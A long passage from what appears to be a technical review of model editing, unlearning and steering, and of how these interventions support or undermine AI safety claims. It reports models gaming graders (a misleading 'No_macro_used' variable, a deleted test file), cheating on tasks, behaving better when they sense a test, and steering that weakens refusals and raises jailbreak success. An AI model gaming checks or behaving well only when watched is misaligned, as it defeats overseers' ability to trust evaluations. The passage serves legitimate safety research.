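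The edit spread to the related fact, making the newly correct answer more than three times as likely. But the probability of the edited answer rose much more. After editing with ROME, the correct answer was more likely than the edited answer on only 35% of questions.

The team reduced this overshoot by training the edit to imitate how an unedited model reasons when the new fact appears in its prompt. With ROME, the edited answer fell from 41% to 11%, while the correct answer barely changed, from 18.0% to 17.2%. The edit could therefore spread without most of the excess.

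Questions that share only the subject or only the relation with the edited fact show where the excess comes from. The figures are the probability that GPT-J assigns to the edited answer, which is wrong for all of these questions.

| Question | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject ("When was Microsoft founded?") | 0.63% | 54.15% | 33.45% | 37.5% |
| Same relation ("Who is the founder of Amazon?") | 0.31% | 2.51% | 0.95% | 56.46% |

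ROME and MEMIT overshoot mainly on other prompts about the edited subject, as expected from their design. In a model like GPT-J, the state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft was founded in" therefore produce the same key at "Microsoft", and the edited matrix adds the same vector to both. Only the later layers can process the two prompts differently, and the main loss in step 1 covers just one of them. A prompt about Amazon produces a different key, so the edit affects it much less.

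### Negation and gradient similarity

The same reasoning predicts trouble with negation, because the word "not" comes after the name and so cannot change the key. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, edited models to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. The models then completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" as well. This is a reversal, because the edit should make "Syria" less likely there. Across facts, the more an edit raised the likelihood of the new answer in the plain sentence, the more it raised it in the negated one. Some of the failure may predate the edit, though, if the unedited models already ignored negation in sentences about true facts.

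Edited models also repeated the edited answer when asked about related facts, instead of giving the answer that follows from the edit. When Qin and colleagues asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the model gave the edited answer, "Syria", instead of "Arabic".

They explain these errors by how similar two facts are in the model's weights. For each fact, they calculate the gradient $g$ of its answer's probability with respect to the weights, then take the cosine similarity of the two gradients. If an edit were one small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of fact $x$, the probability of the answer to question $y$ would change by about

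$$\eta\, g_x^\top g_y = \eta\,\|g_x\|\,\|g_y\|\cos(g_x, g_y)$$

When the similarity is high, both answers become more likely together, whether or not the facts are logically related. The edit doesn't spread if the similarity is near zero. ROME and MEMIT make larger changes to only a few matrices, so the formula is a rough guide for them.

Qin and colleagues tested the idea with ROME and MEMIT in GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B. The correlation between gradient similarity and how well related facts updated reached 0.85. The negated sentences had high gradient similarity to the original ones, and "Syria" as the answer to the language question had much higher similarity to the edit than "Arabic" did. In a bilingual model, similarity between the two languages was close to zero, and edits in one language mostly did not carry over to the other.

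The abstract attributes all these failures to low gradient similarity, which would stop an edit from spreading where it should. That fits the bilingual result but not the negated sentences, which are better explained by high similarity spreading the edit where it shouldn't go. The evidence is correlational, and part of the correlation may arise because the results form two clusters, successful and unsuccessful edits. For facts that should have stayed the same, gradient similarity did not correlate significantly with the change.

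### Neighboring facts in 2026

In newer work, activations predicted the side effects of edits better than gradients did. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between facts in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* as the cosine similarity of their residual streams at the subject's last token in one middle layer. They tested five editing methods on three models, using 1,000 pairs of an edited and an unedited fact for each model. Activation similarity had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the change in the unedited fact, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity.

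Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise correlations. They also measured only the size of each change, not its direction. Their method can suggest which facts to check after an edit, including facts on unrelated topics, but it can't predict a reversal.

The arithmetic of the weight change explains why similar states matter. Let $r = v^* - Wk$ be the change an edit makes to the value. The simplest weight change that produces it also changes the value for any other key $k'$ by

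$$\frac{k^\top k'}{k^\top k}\; r$$

ROME and MEMIT adjust for other keys to reduce this spillover, but it still grows with $r$. In an invented example, the old answer leads the new one by 4 logits for both the edited fact and a neighboring fact whose key overlaps the edited key by 0.6. Bringing the edited fact to an even split between the two answers takes a shift of 4 logits. If the neighbor responds in proportion to the overlap, it shifts by 2.4 and keeps its old answer. Raising the new answer to 99% on the edited fact takes 8.6 logits, so the neighbor shifts by about 5.2 and its answer changes. Overshooting on the edited fact can therefore make a neighboring fact wrong when a smaller edit would have left it correct.

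*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of damage happens in GPT-J. It used RippleEdits, a benchmark from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) that tests whether an edit changes the facts it should and leaves others unchanged. For instance, giving the musician Prince a new sibling should change the answer to a question about his siblings' professions but not to one about his mother.

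Averaged over five editing methods, edits correctly changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but they also turned 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same from right to wrong. The method that preserved facts best still corrupted 54.5% of those that should have stayed the same. The damage was more common when the keys of the edited facts were closer to those of the facts meant to be preserved, although Huang and colleagues caution that they did not vary closeness experimentally.

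These rates look much worse than the small same-relation effects in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. One reason is probably that the neighbors in RippleEdits include other facts about the edited subject, which can share its key. A benchmark that tests only facts about other subjects would miss much of this damage.

### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layers to edit. They added noise to the subject's tokens, restored one internal state from the clean run, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. If the restored states store the fact, editing those layers should work best.

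In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J got right. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

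ROME's rewrite scores averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation between facts to explain. A successful edit isn't evidence that the layer stored the fact, because ROME's first step searches until it finds a vector that produces the answer. Edits can therefore work even in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

Hase and colleagues also tried a task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to restore the model's correct answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing results were somewhat related to editing success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

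Later work mostly supports them. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) optimized changes to internal representations and found that changes at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. On biographies in GPT2-XL, the accuracy of the new text was 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best single layer and 0.69 with the layer selected using causal tracing.

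Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Some editing methods still rely on tracing, including *Moir* (2026), which used it to choose a range of layers in six models. Park and Jo found that the best layers to edit overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, and chose layers by measuring edits directly.

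A different kind of localization may still help. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied how models recall facts and edited the components that look up facts about a subject. Compared with edits to other components, these edits held up better when the question format changed, were more resistant to attempts to relearn the old fact, and had fewer side effects. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who tested causal tracing and measured mainly whether the new answer appeared, because edits in many locations can produce a new answer even if fewer of them may replace the old knowledge.

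### Forgetting more than a model that never learned

Unlearning can be judged against a model retrained from scratch without the data, which is a clearer reference than editing has. Retraining is usually too expensive, but researchers can do it for small test cases. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) uses the example of a fictitious author whose parents were a florist and a game developer. When asked about the parents, a model retrained without those facts answered that they were a doctor and a military officer. Successful unlearning should produce plausible guesses like these rather than silence or nonsense.

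An unlearned model overshoots if it assigns the removed text a lower probability than a model retrained without that text does. Overshooting can reveal what was removed. *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a patient who wants their records removed from a diagnostic model. If the model's loss on those records is abnormally high, an outsider can infer that they were in the training data and link the patient to the disease.

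MUSE measures this by how well the loss distinguishes the forgotten texts from similar texts the model never saw:

$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

AUC here is the probability that a random forgotten text has a higher loss than a random unseen one. The retrained model's AUC is about 0.5 because it was trained on neither kind of text. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.9 scores +0.8 and has forgotten too much, while one with an AUC of 0.1 scores −0.8 and has forgotten too little. Only one of the eight unlearning methods Lee and colleagues tested avoided severe leakage in either direction.

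Methods that maximize the error on the forgotten data tend to overshoot in this way because, as with editing, their objective has no stopping point. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) proves that if the forgotten examples are a large random sample of the training data, a model that never saw them should almost always score about as well on them as on test data. If such a model gets 80% of test questions right, good unlearning should leave the original model near 80% on the forgotten ones, not 0%.

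*Confess What You Know* (2026) studies requests to forget text the model never saw. Unlearning is meant to produce a model that behaves as if it had never learned the text. This model already does, so any drop in the text's probability is an overshoot. When a request mixed memorized and unseen text, the unseen text caused most of the damage to knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

*FaLW* (2026) reports over-forgetting in classifiers: an unlearning method called SalUn consistently gave the forgotten examples lower probabilities than a model retrained without them did. Some of the evidence for language models is less direct. *Leak@k* (2025) added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The model chose it 12.4% of the time before unlearning with a method called NPO and 94.2% of the time afterward. The unlearned model also wrote gibberish,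 which the paper treats as a degree of over-unlearning. But the paper has no comparison model that never learned the biology, so the size of any overshoot is unknown.

On multiple-choice questions, chance accuracy is a useful substitute for a retrained model's score. With four options, a model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25%. A model that scores only 5% must still contain information about the correct answer to pick it so rarely, and someone could recover the answer by finding the option it picks least. A score below chance would therefore overshoot the forgetting target and be evidence that the knowledge is still there.

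Removing some facts from a model can also damage its knowledge of others. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a small model on the jobs and university majors of fictitious people, then tried to remove some of the jobs. RMU, which pushes the model's internal states for the text to be forgotten toward one random vector, reduced accuracy on jobs to near chance, but it also reduced accuracy on the same people's majors from 99% to 19%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. The team's own method, which only makes the states uninformative about the next token, kept accuracy on majors at 97%.

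### How the causes compare with temporary interventions

The main cause of overconfident edits is easier to establish than most causes of overshoot in patching or steering, because researchers can observe the optimization pushing the new answer past normal confidence, stop it earlier and measure the difference. Spillover to neighboring facts resembles the side effects of steering, but an edit's spillover depends on the input, because the change to the matrix affects the output more when a key resembles the edited one.

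Compensation is harder to assess because editing experiments usually score the final answer, which combines the edited layer's output with everything later layers do in response. If later layers counteract the edit, they also do so during step 1, so gradient descent can overcome the effect by making $\delta$ larger. If they cancel 70% of the new signal, $\delta$ has to supply more than three times as much to have the same effect on the answer. Compensation would then be invisible on the edited prompt but could cause an overshoot on prompts where later layers don't cancel the signal. Researchers could test this by repeating the edited run with later components held at their unedited outputs, then comparing the change in the answer across prompts.

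## What this means for safety claims based on interventions

On a task such as IOI, researchers know the right answer and can compare an intervention with an ordinary run. Safety claims are harder to check because they concern what a model will do in use, where nobody changes its activations. Four such claims often rely on evidence from interventions: that a component causes an unsafe behavior, that steering makes a model safer, that a model behaves well even when it doesn't represent its situation as a test, and that a model has lost some dangerous knowledge. Overshoot and reversal can undermine all four by hiding a danger or suggesting one that isn't there.

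### Claims that a component causes an unsafe behavior

A researcher might ablate a component, find that the model deceives users less often, and infer that the component causes deception. The measured effect can be larger or smaller than the component's actual effect, or have the opposite sign.

| Problem | Likely error | Measurement that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Later components compensate (self-repair) | The component looks less important than it is, or appears to prevent deception | Weaken the component in steps, and ablate it together with suspected compensators |
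| The substituted value misleads later layers | The component looks too important | Repeat the ablation with several replacement values |
| The effect depends on the rest of the model | Either direction | Patch from clean to corrupted and from corrupted to clean |
| A trained direction produces the effect | The site looks too important, or the model may not normally use it | Copy the whole state at the same site |

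Researchers can be falsely reassured if they underestimate or overestimate a component's role in a behavior. If they underestimate it, they leave the component in place. If they overestimate it, they may remove the component, see the behavior disappear on the test prompts, and consider the problem solved even though the usual cause is still there.

Despite these problems, observation alone can't establish what causes a behavior. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a training episode in which the model was told not to use macros. The model used them anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", to its script. Its written output never mentioned a grader. Anthropic also examined the model's activations with an activation verbalizer, a tool that translates activations into text, and the translations described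 the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train such a tool together with a second network that has to rebuild the activation from the text.

Anthropic says it did not test whether this hidden awareness of a grader affected what the model did. In another episode, the model deleted a test file. The verbalizer detected reasoning about a grader on about 10% of tokens, but sparse autoencoder features showed no sign of it, and Anthropic suspects that its autoencoders missed the concept. Suppressing the representation and checking whether the model still adds the variable or deletes the file would directly test whether the representation contributes to these actions.

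Suppressing the representation might instead make the model add false markers more often. If random changes of the same size did not have this effect, the representation would still causally influence the behavior. The researcher would have to abandon the predicted direction of the effect and find out whether the reversal came from the representation itself or from later components.

### Claims that steering makes a model safer

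Developers who steer a model usually check that the target behavior improves and that standard test scores don't drop. These checks don't establish that the model is safe to use, because steering may have weakened a safeguard that the tests don't measure.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish three ways an intervention can avoid side effects. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps closely related behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests when the aim is to stop it refusing harmless ones. Robust specificity means those related behaviors persist when the inputs change, including under adversarial prompts. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity at least in part, and none tested robust specificity.

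Researchers tested five steering methods on instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. All five made the models refuse fewer harmless requests while largely preserving general abilities and refusal of harmful requests. But all five also made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, even when the researchers built the steering to preserve refusal of harmful requests. In a second experiment, the researchers steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models did so, and still answered accurately when given no text, but irrelevant or misleading texts influenced them more.

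Ordinary tests may miss the damage from steering because the model loses safety margin but still refuses. In an invented example, a model refuses whenever an internal score is above 0, and a harmful request scores 5. Steering and an adversarial prompt each lower the score by 3. Either alone leaves it at 2, so the model still refuses, but together they lower it to −1, and the model complies. The refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests stays at 100% after steering, even though most of the margin is gone. Measuring the logit difference between refusing and complying could reveal the loss earlier.

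Steering can weaken refusal even when it targets an unrelated behavior. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) added CAA vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. Depending on the trait, steering raised this rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The changes were typically below 15 points without adversarial prompts, but some traits raised the rate by more than 30 points when such prompts were used. This is consistent with the idea that steering reduces a model's safety margin.

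The meaning of a trait did not reliably predict how steering toward it would affect safety. Steering toward sycophancy generally made the models less safe, as one might expect, but steering toward coordinating with other AI systems made them safer. A better predictor was the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction, which is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. With one type of adversarial prompt, this similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variance in the effect of steering in five models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction consistently reduced its effect on safety, which is causal evidence that this part contributes to the effect.

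Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. In Qwen 32B, raising the cosine similarity by 0.1 reduced attack success by about 19 more points per unit of steering strength, compared with about 4 in Llama 7B. But cosine similarity ignores length, and their formula does not scale the vectors to a common length, so longer vectors in the larger models could account for part of the difference.

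In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects across a wider range of behaviors, using a benchmark of 17 datasets. They steered Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with five methods, targeting bias, harmful output or hallucination, and then measured ten behaviors they had not steered, including sycophancy, reasoning and moral judgment. How well steering worked and how large its side effects were depended on the combination of method, model and target. Some combinations had severe side effects, even though the researchers usually discarded any vector that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions.

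Their effectiveness score averages the following quantity over the target behaviors, where $y$ is the unsteered score on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{y_{\text{steered}} - y}{1 - y}$$

Raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5, because it closes half the gap to a perfect score. Lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.5 counts as −4, which cancels eight gains of 0.5. One reversal on a behavior the model already handled well can therefore dominate the average. Siu and colleagues also report each behavior separately.

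Errors in these claims mostly overstate safety, because developers adjust the steering until the standard scores look acceptable. A vector that increases refusal can also score well on safety while making the model less useful, so Li and colleagues also count refusals of harmless requests. To support a claim of improved safety, a developer would need to test related safeguards with adversarial prompts at the steering strength used in deployment. Measuring similarity to the refusal direction is a quick way to find vectors that need closer testing, but the result for Qwen 3B shows that it can't replace the tests.

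### Claims that a model behaves well without test awareness

Current models can often tell that they are being tested. If a model behaves well only for that reason, its test scores overstate how safe it is in use. Developers have tried to measure this by subtracting a vector that represents being tested. If the model still behaves well, they infer that its good behavior doesn't depend on recognizing the test.

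Anthropic first used the method in a system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that suppressing the features made the model mention being tested much less often and in some cases increased misaligned behavior. Anthropic repeated the experiment with somewhat different vectors and tests on Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

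Most of the vectors are differences between activations on paired prompts. One pair contrasts an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation. The controls for the two later models came from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The table gives the results of automated audits, in which another model tests the target in many scenarios and a judge scores its behavior. Strength is relative to the average length of an activation in the middle layer.

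| Model | What Anthropic suppressed | Misaligned behavior | Random controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Several vectors and autoencoder features in the middle layer, strength 0.25 | Typically rose modestly | Similar but weaker effects |
| Opus 4.6 | Four vectors across all layers, strength 0.1 | Rose moderately with one vector | Much smaller effects, as with the other three vectors |
| Mythos Preview | Three vectors across all layers, strength 0.1 | Rose moderately with all three | Smaller or not significant |

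In each case, Anthropic chose roughly the highest steering strength that kept strange outputs negligible. With the most effective vector, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Steered Mythos Preview still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6, although Anthropic ran this test on an early version of the model.

Results on narrower tests were mixed. In Opus 4.5, suppressing test awareness slightly increased blackmail in one scenario but had no effect in two others, about sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. On tests of deception and sycophancy, several vectors made the model behave worse and some made it behave better, but random vectors sometimes had effects of similar size. Anthropic concluded that test awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on those two tests. Opus 4.6 scored near zero on all five tests, whatever the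 researchers suppressed.

A result near zero is reassuring only if steering suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and a drop in written mentions of testing is only partial evidence that it did. Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for unwritten test awareness with a tool that interprets activations. In the blackmail scenario, steering nearly eliminated written mentions of testing, but the rate of unwritten awareness remained fairly high. The prompt still contained every clue that the scenario was artificial, so later layers could have recognized the test again.

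The level of awareness remaining after steering is also uncertain. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the tool's interpretation of any one of them mentioned a test. If the tool wrongly detected awareness on 2% of tokens, independently, it would flag $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$ of transcripts in which the model had no awareness of being tested. The fall in measured awareness after steering is therefore better evidence than the level that remained.

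The UK AI Security Institute also found that a model can mention tests less often without getting worse at recognizing them. In its results, which Anthropic published in the Opus 4.5 card, an early version of that model mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. When asked directly, however, it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use.

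If a model still behaves well after an intervention meant to suppress test awareness, the likely error is to overstate its safety, because compensation, an inverted vector or incomplete suppression could each leave it acting as it does in a test. It would help to measure test awareness without relying on what the model says, and to try several vectors and strengths.

### Hidden conduct or a damaged model

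When suppressing a model's evaluation awareness increases misaligned behavior, the increase may show how the model behaves without that awareness. But it may also come from damage caused by the steering. In the Opus 4.5 audits, steering with random features also increased misaligned behavior, and Anthropic attributed some of the rise to steering that pushed the model out of distribution.

Anthropic suggests a different possibility for Opus 4.6. The model may recognize attempts at misuse partly by suspecting that it is being tested, including in real use. If so, suppressing the suspicion removes a working safeguard. The rise would then be a real effect of the representation, but it would not show how the model behaves without the intervention.

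The results for Opus 4.6 fit this account fairly well. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, where recognizing bad intentions matters most. Increases in power-seeking and unprompted deception were smaller, and there was almost no misbehavior in the sabotage scenario. In Mythos Preview, cooperation with misuse also rose most, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception even after steering. This is evidence against a hidden tendency toward sabotage, but it is weak because the models may still have recognized the sabotage tests as tests.

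Random controls help only if they disrupt the model as much as the test vector does. Vectors of equal length can change the output by very different amounts, so a test vector along a sensitive direction could cause more damage than the controls for reasons unrelated to testing. Matching the vectors by their effect on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, would make the comparison fairer. Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges would also show whether the rise depends on unusually high or low activations.

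The choice of contrast also matters. One of the Mythos Preview vectors came from prompts about agents that behave differently when observed. Suppressing this vector might reduce the model's sense of being watched, its tendency to act two-faced, or both. One effect could increase misaligned behavior while the other reduces it, so even a small net change would be hard to interpret.

Changing the prompt tests the same question without editing the activations. In a tentative experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an easy way to cheat. Adding a sentence that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Steering damage can't explain this difference. But the added sentence could have worked as a hint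 not to cheat, and the result covers only one task, which peralice chose because this prompt change had been informative in earlier work.

Later system cards have also reported how often test awareness influences behavior, which is different from how much it changes behavior. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge using internal evidence connected test awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The 43% could include many small changes in wording or a few very important choices.

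### Claims that dangerous knowledge is gone

If a model fails questions about a dangerous subject after unlearning or a weight edit, a developer may infer that the knowledge is gone. When this inference is wrong, it usually overstates how much was removed, because a model can have knowledge that it does not express. A score below chance would even be evidence that the knowledge remains, as in the over-forgetting cases.

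Tests of Opus 4.6 show that a low score can be misleading. On three tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, later versions of the model scored lower than earlier ones because they refused more often. A version that Anthropic had trained without safeguards didn't refuse, and scored highly. These tests did not involve unlearning, but if the low scores had come after an unlearning procedure, they could easily have looked like successful removal of the targeted knowledge.

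Researchers can also use steering to look for knowledge that a model does not express. Anthropic suppressed representations of refusal and of being tested in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 while the models answered questions on laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. Scores did not change significantly, so Anthropic found no sign that the models were hiding what they knew. But these questions cover ordinary biology, and Anthropic distinguishes them from its tests for dangerous capabilities.

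A higher score would have been more conclusive than an unchanged one. A steering vector is the same for every question, so it can't supply the right answers to different questions. It can push the model toward one answer letter, but on four-option questions whose right answers are spread evenly over the letters, always choosing the same letter would score only 25%. A score well above chance after steering would therefore mean that the model still had the knowledge. An unchanged score could mean that the knowledge is gone, that something else is blocking it, or that the steering was too weak or in the wrong direction.

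To support a claim of removal, a developer would need to show that the model scores about the same on questions about the material as a model that never learned it, across several question formats and without refusals. Measuring how much retraining restores the knowledge would also help. If retraining on a few examples restores answers to questions those examples don't cover, much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

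### How far developers rely on these methods

Developers increasingly use model internals in safety work, but more often to observe models than to intervene on them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may catch fewer problems. Another is that models have caused real incidents, and investigators want to know what drove the models' decisions.

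Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly, because written reasoning may become less informative. These monitors only need to detect a behavior, not prove what caused it. The errors described in this section therefore matter more for investigations into why a model acted as it did, which need causal evidence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes Anthropic's work on test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. That work used steering to check whether the model's good behavior depended partly on recognizing the test, which its answers could not show.

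These methods also inform formal judgments of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment would probably have been noticed, and bases this partly on the company's alignment assessment. It also lists a limitation, which is that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Steering experiments are one part of such assessments, alongside behavioral audits and outside testing, so an error in one experiment would not by itself overturn the conclusion.

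### An invented audit, from raw scores to a claim

An auditor runs 1,000 conversations with a model, then repeats them while suppressing a vector that represents being tested. The auditor also repeats them with each of 20 random vectors of the same length in its place.

| Condition | Misaligned answers | Conversations that mention testing |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.0% | 30% |
| Test vector suppressed | 6.0% | 4% |
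| Random vectors, average | 3.5% | 28% |
| Random vectors, adjusted strength, average | 4.2% | 27% |

From the raw scores, the model appears to misbehave three times as often when it doesn't know about the test, an increase of 4.0 points. But random vectors also raise the rate, to 3.5%, so only 2.5 points of the increase are specific to the test vector.

The auditor then finds that the test vector changes the model's predictions on neutral text twice as much as the random vectors do, measured by KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, so multiplying the random vectors' strength by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ makes the disruption about equal. Their average effect rises to 4.2%, which is 1.8 points below the test vector's. The adjusted random vectors range from 2.6% to 5.7%, so the test vector has a larger effect than any of them. If it were just another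 random vector, it would have a 1/21 chance, or about 5%, of ranking first among the 21.

Next, the auditor sorts the misaligned answers by type. Per 1,000 conversations, the test vector produces 45 cases of cooperation with misuse and 15 cases of other kinds. The adjusted random vectors average 27 cases of cooperation with misuse and 15 of other kinds. The whole difference of 18 cases therefore comes from cooperation with misuse.

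To find out why, the auditor asks the model to label the same requests as harmful or harmless. It labels 95% correctly without steering, 94% with the random vectors and 82% with the test vector. Suppressing the test vector has made the model worse at recognizing harmful requests, which could explain the extra cooperation even if the model has no hidden willingness to help with misuse.

Finally, the auditor rewrites the conversations to look more like real use and runs them without steering. Mentions of testing fall from 30% to 9%, and misaligned answers rise from 2.0% to 2.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the change in misaligned answers runs from −0.7 to +1.9 percentage points, so the result isn't clear evidence that the rewriting increases them, but it doesn't rule out a modest increase.

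At most, the audit supports the claim that, on these conversations and at this strength, suppressing the vector increased cooperation with misuse by 1.8 points more than equally disruptive random vectors did on average, probably in part because the model recognized harmful requests less well. It doesn't support a misalignment rate of 6% in real use, or show that the model behaves equally well when it doesn't suspect a test. To estimate the change between the original and rewritten conversations to within half a point, the auditor would need about 6,900 conversations of each kind.
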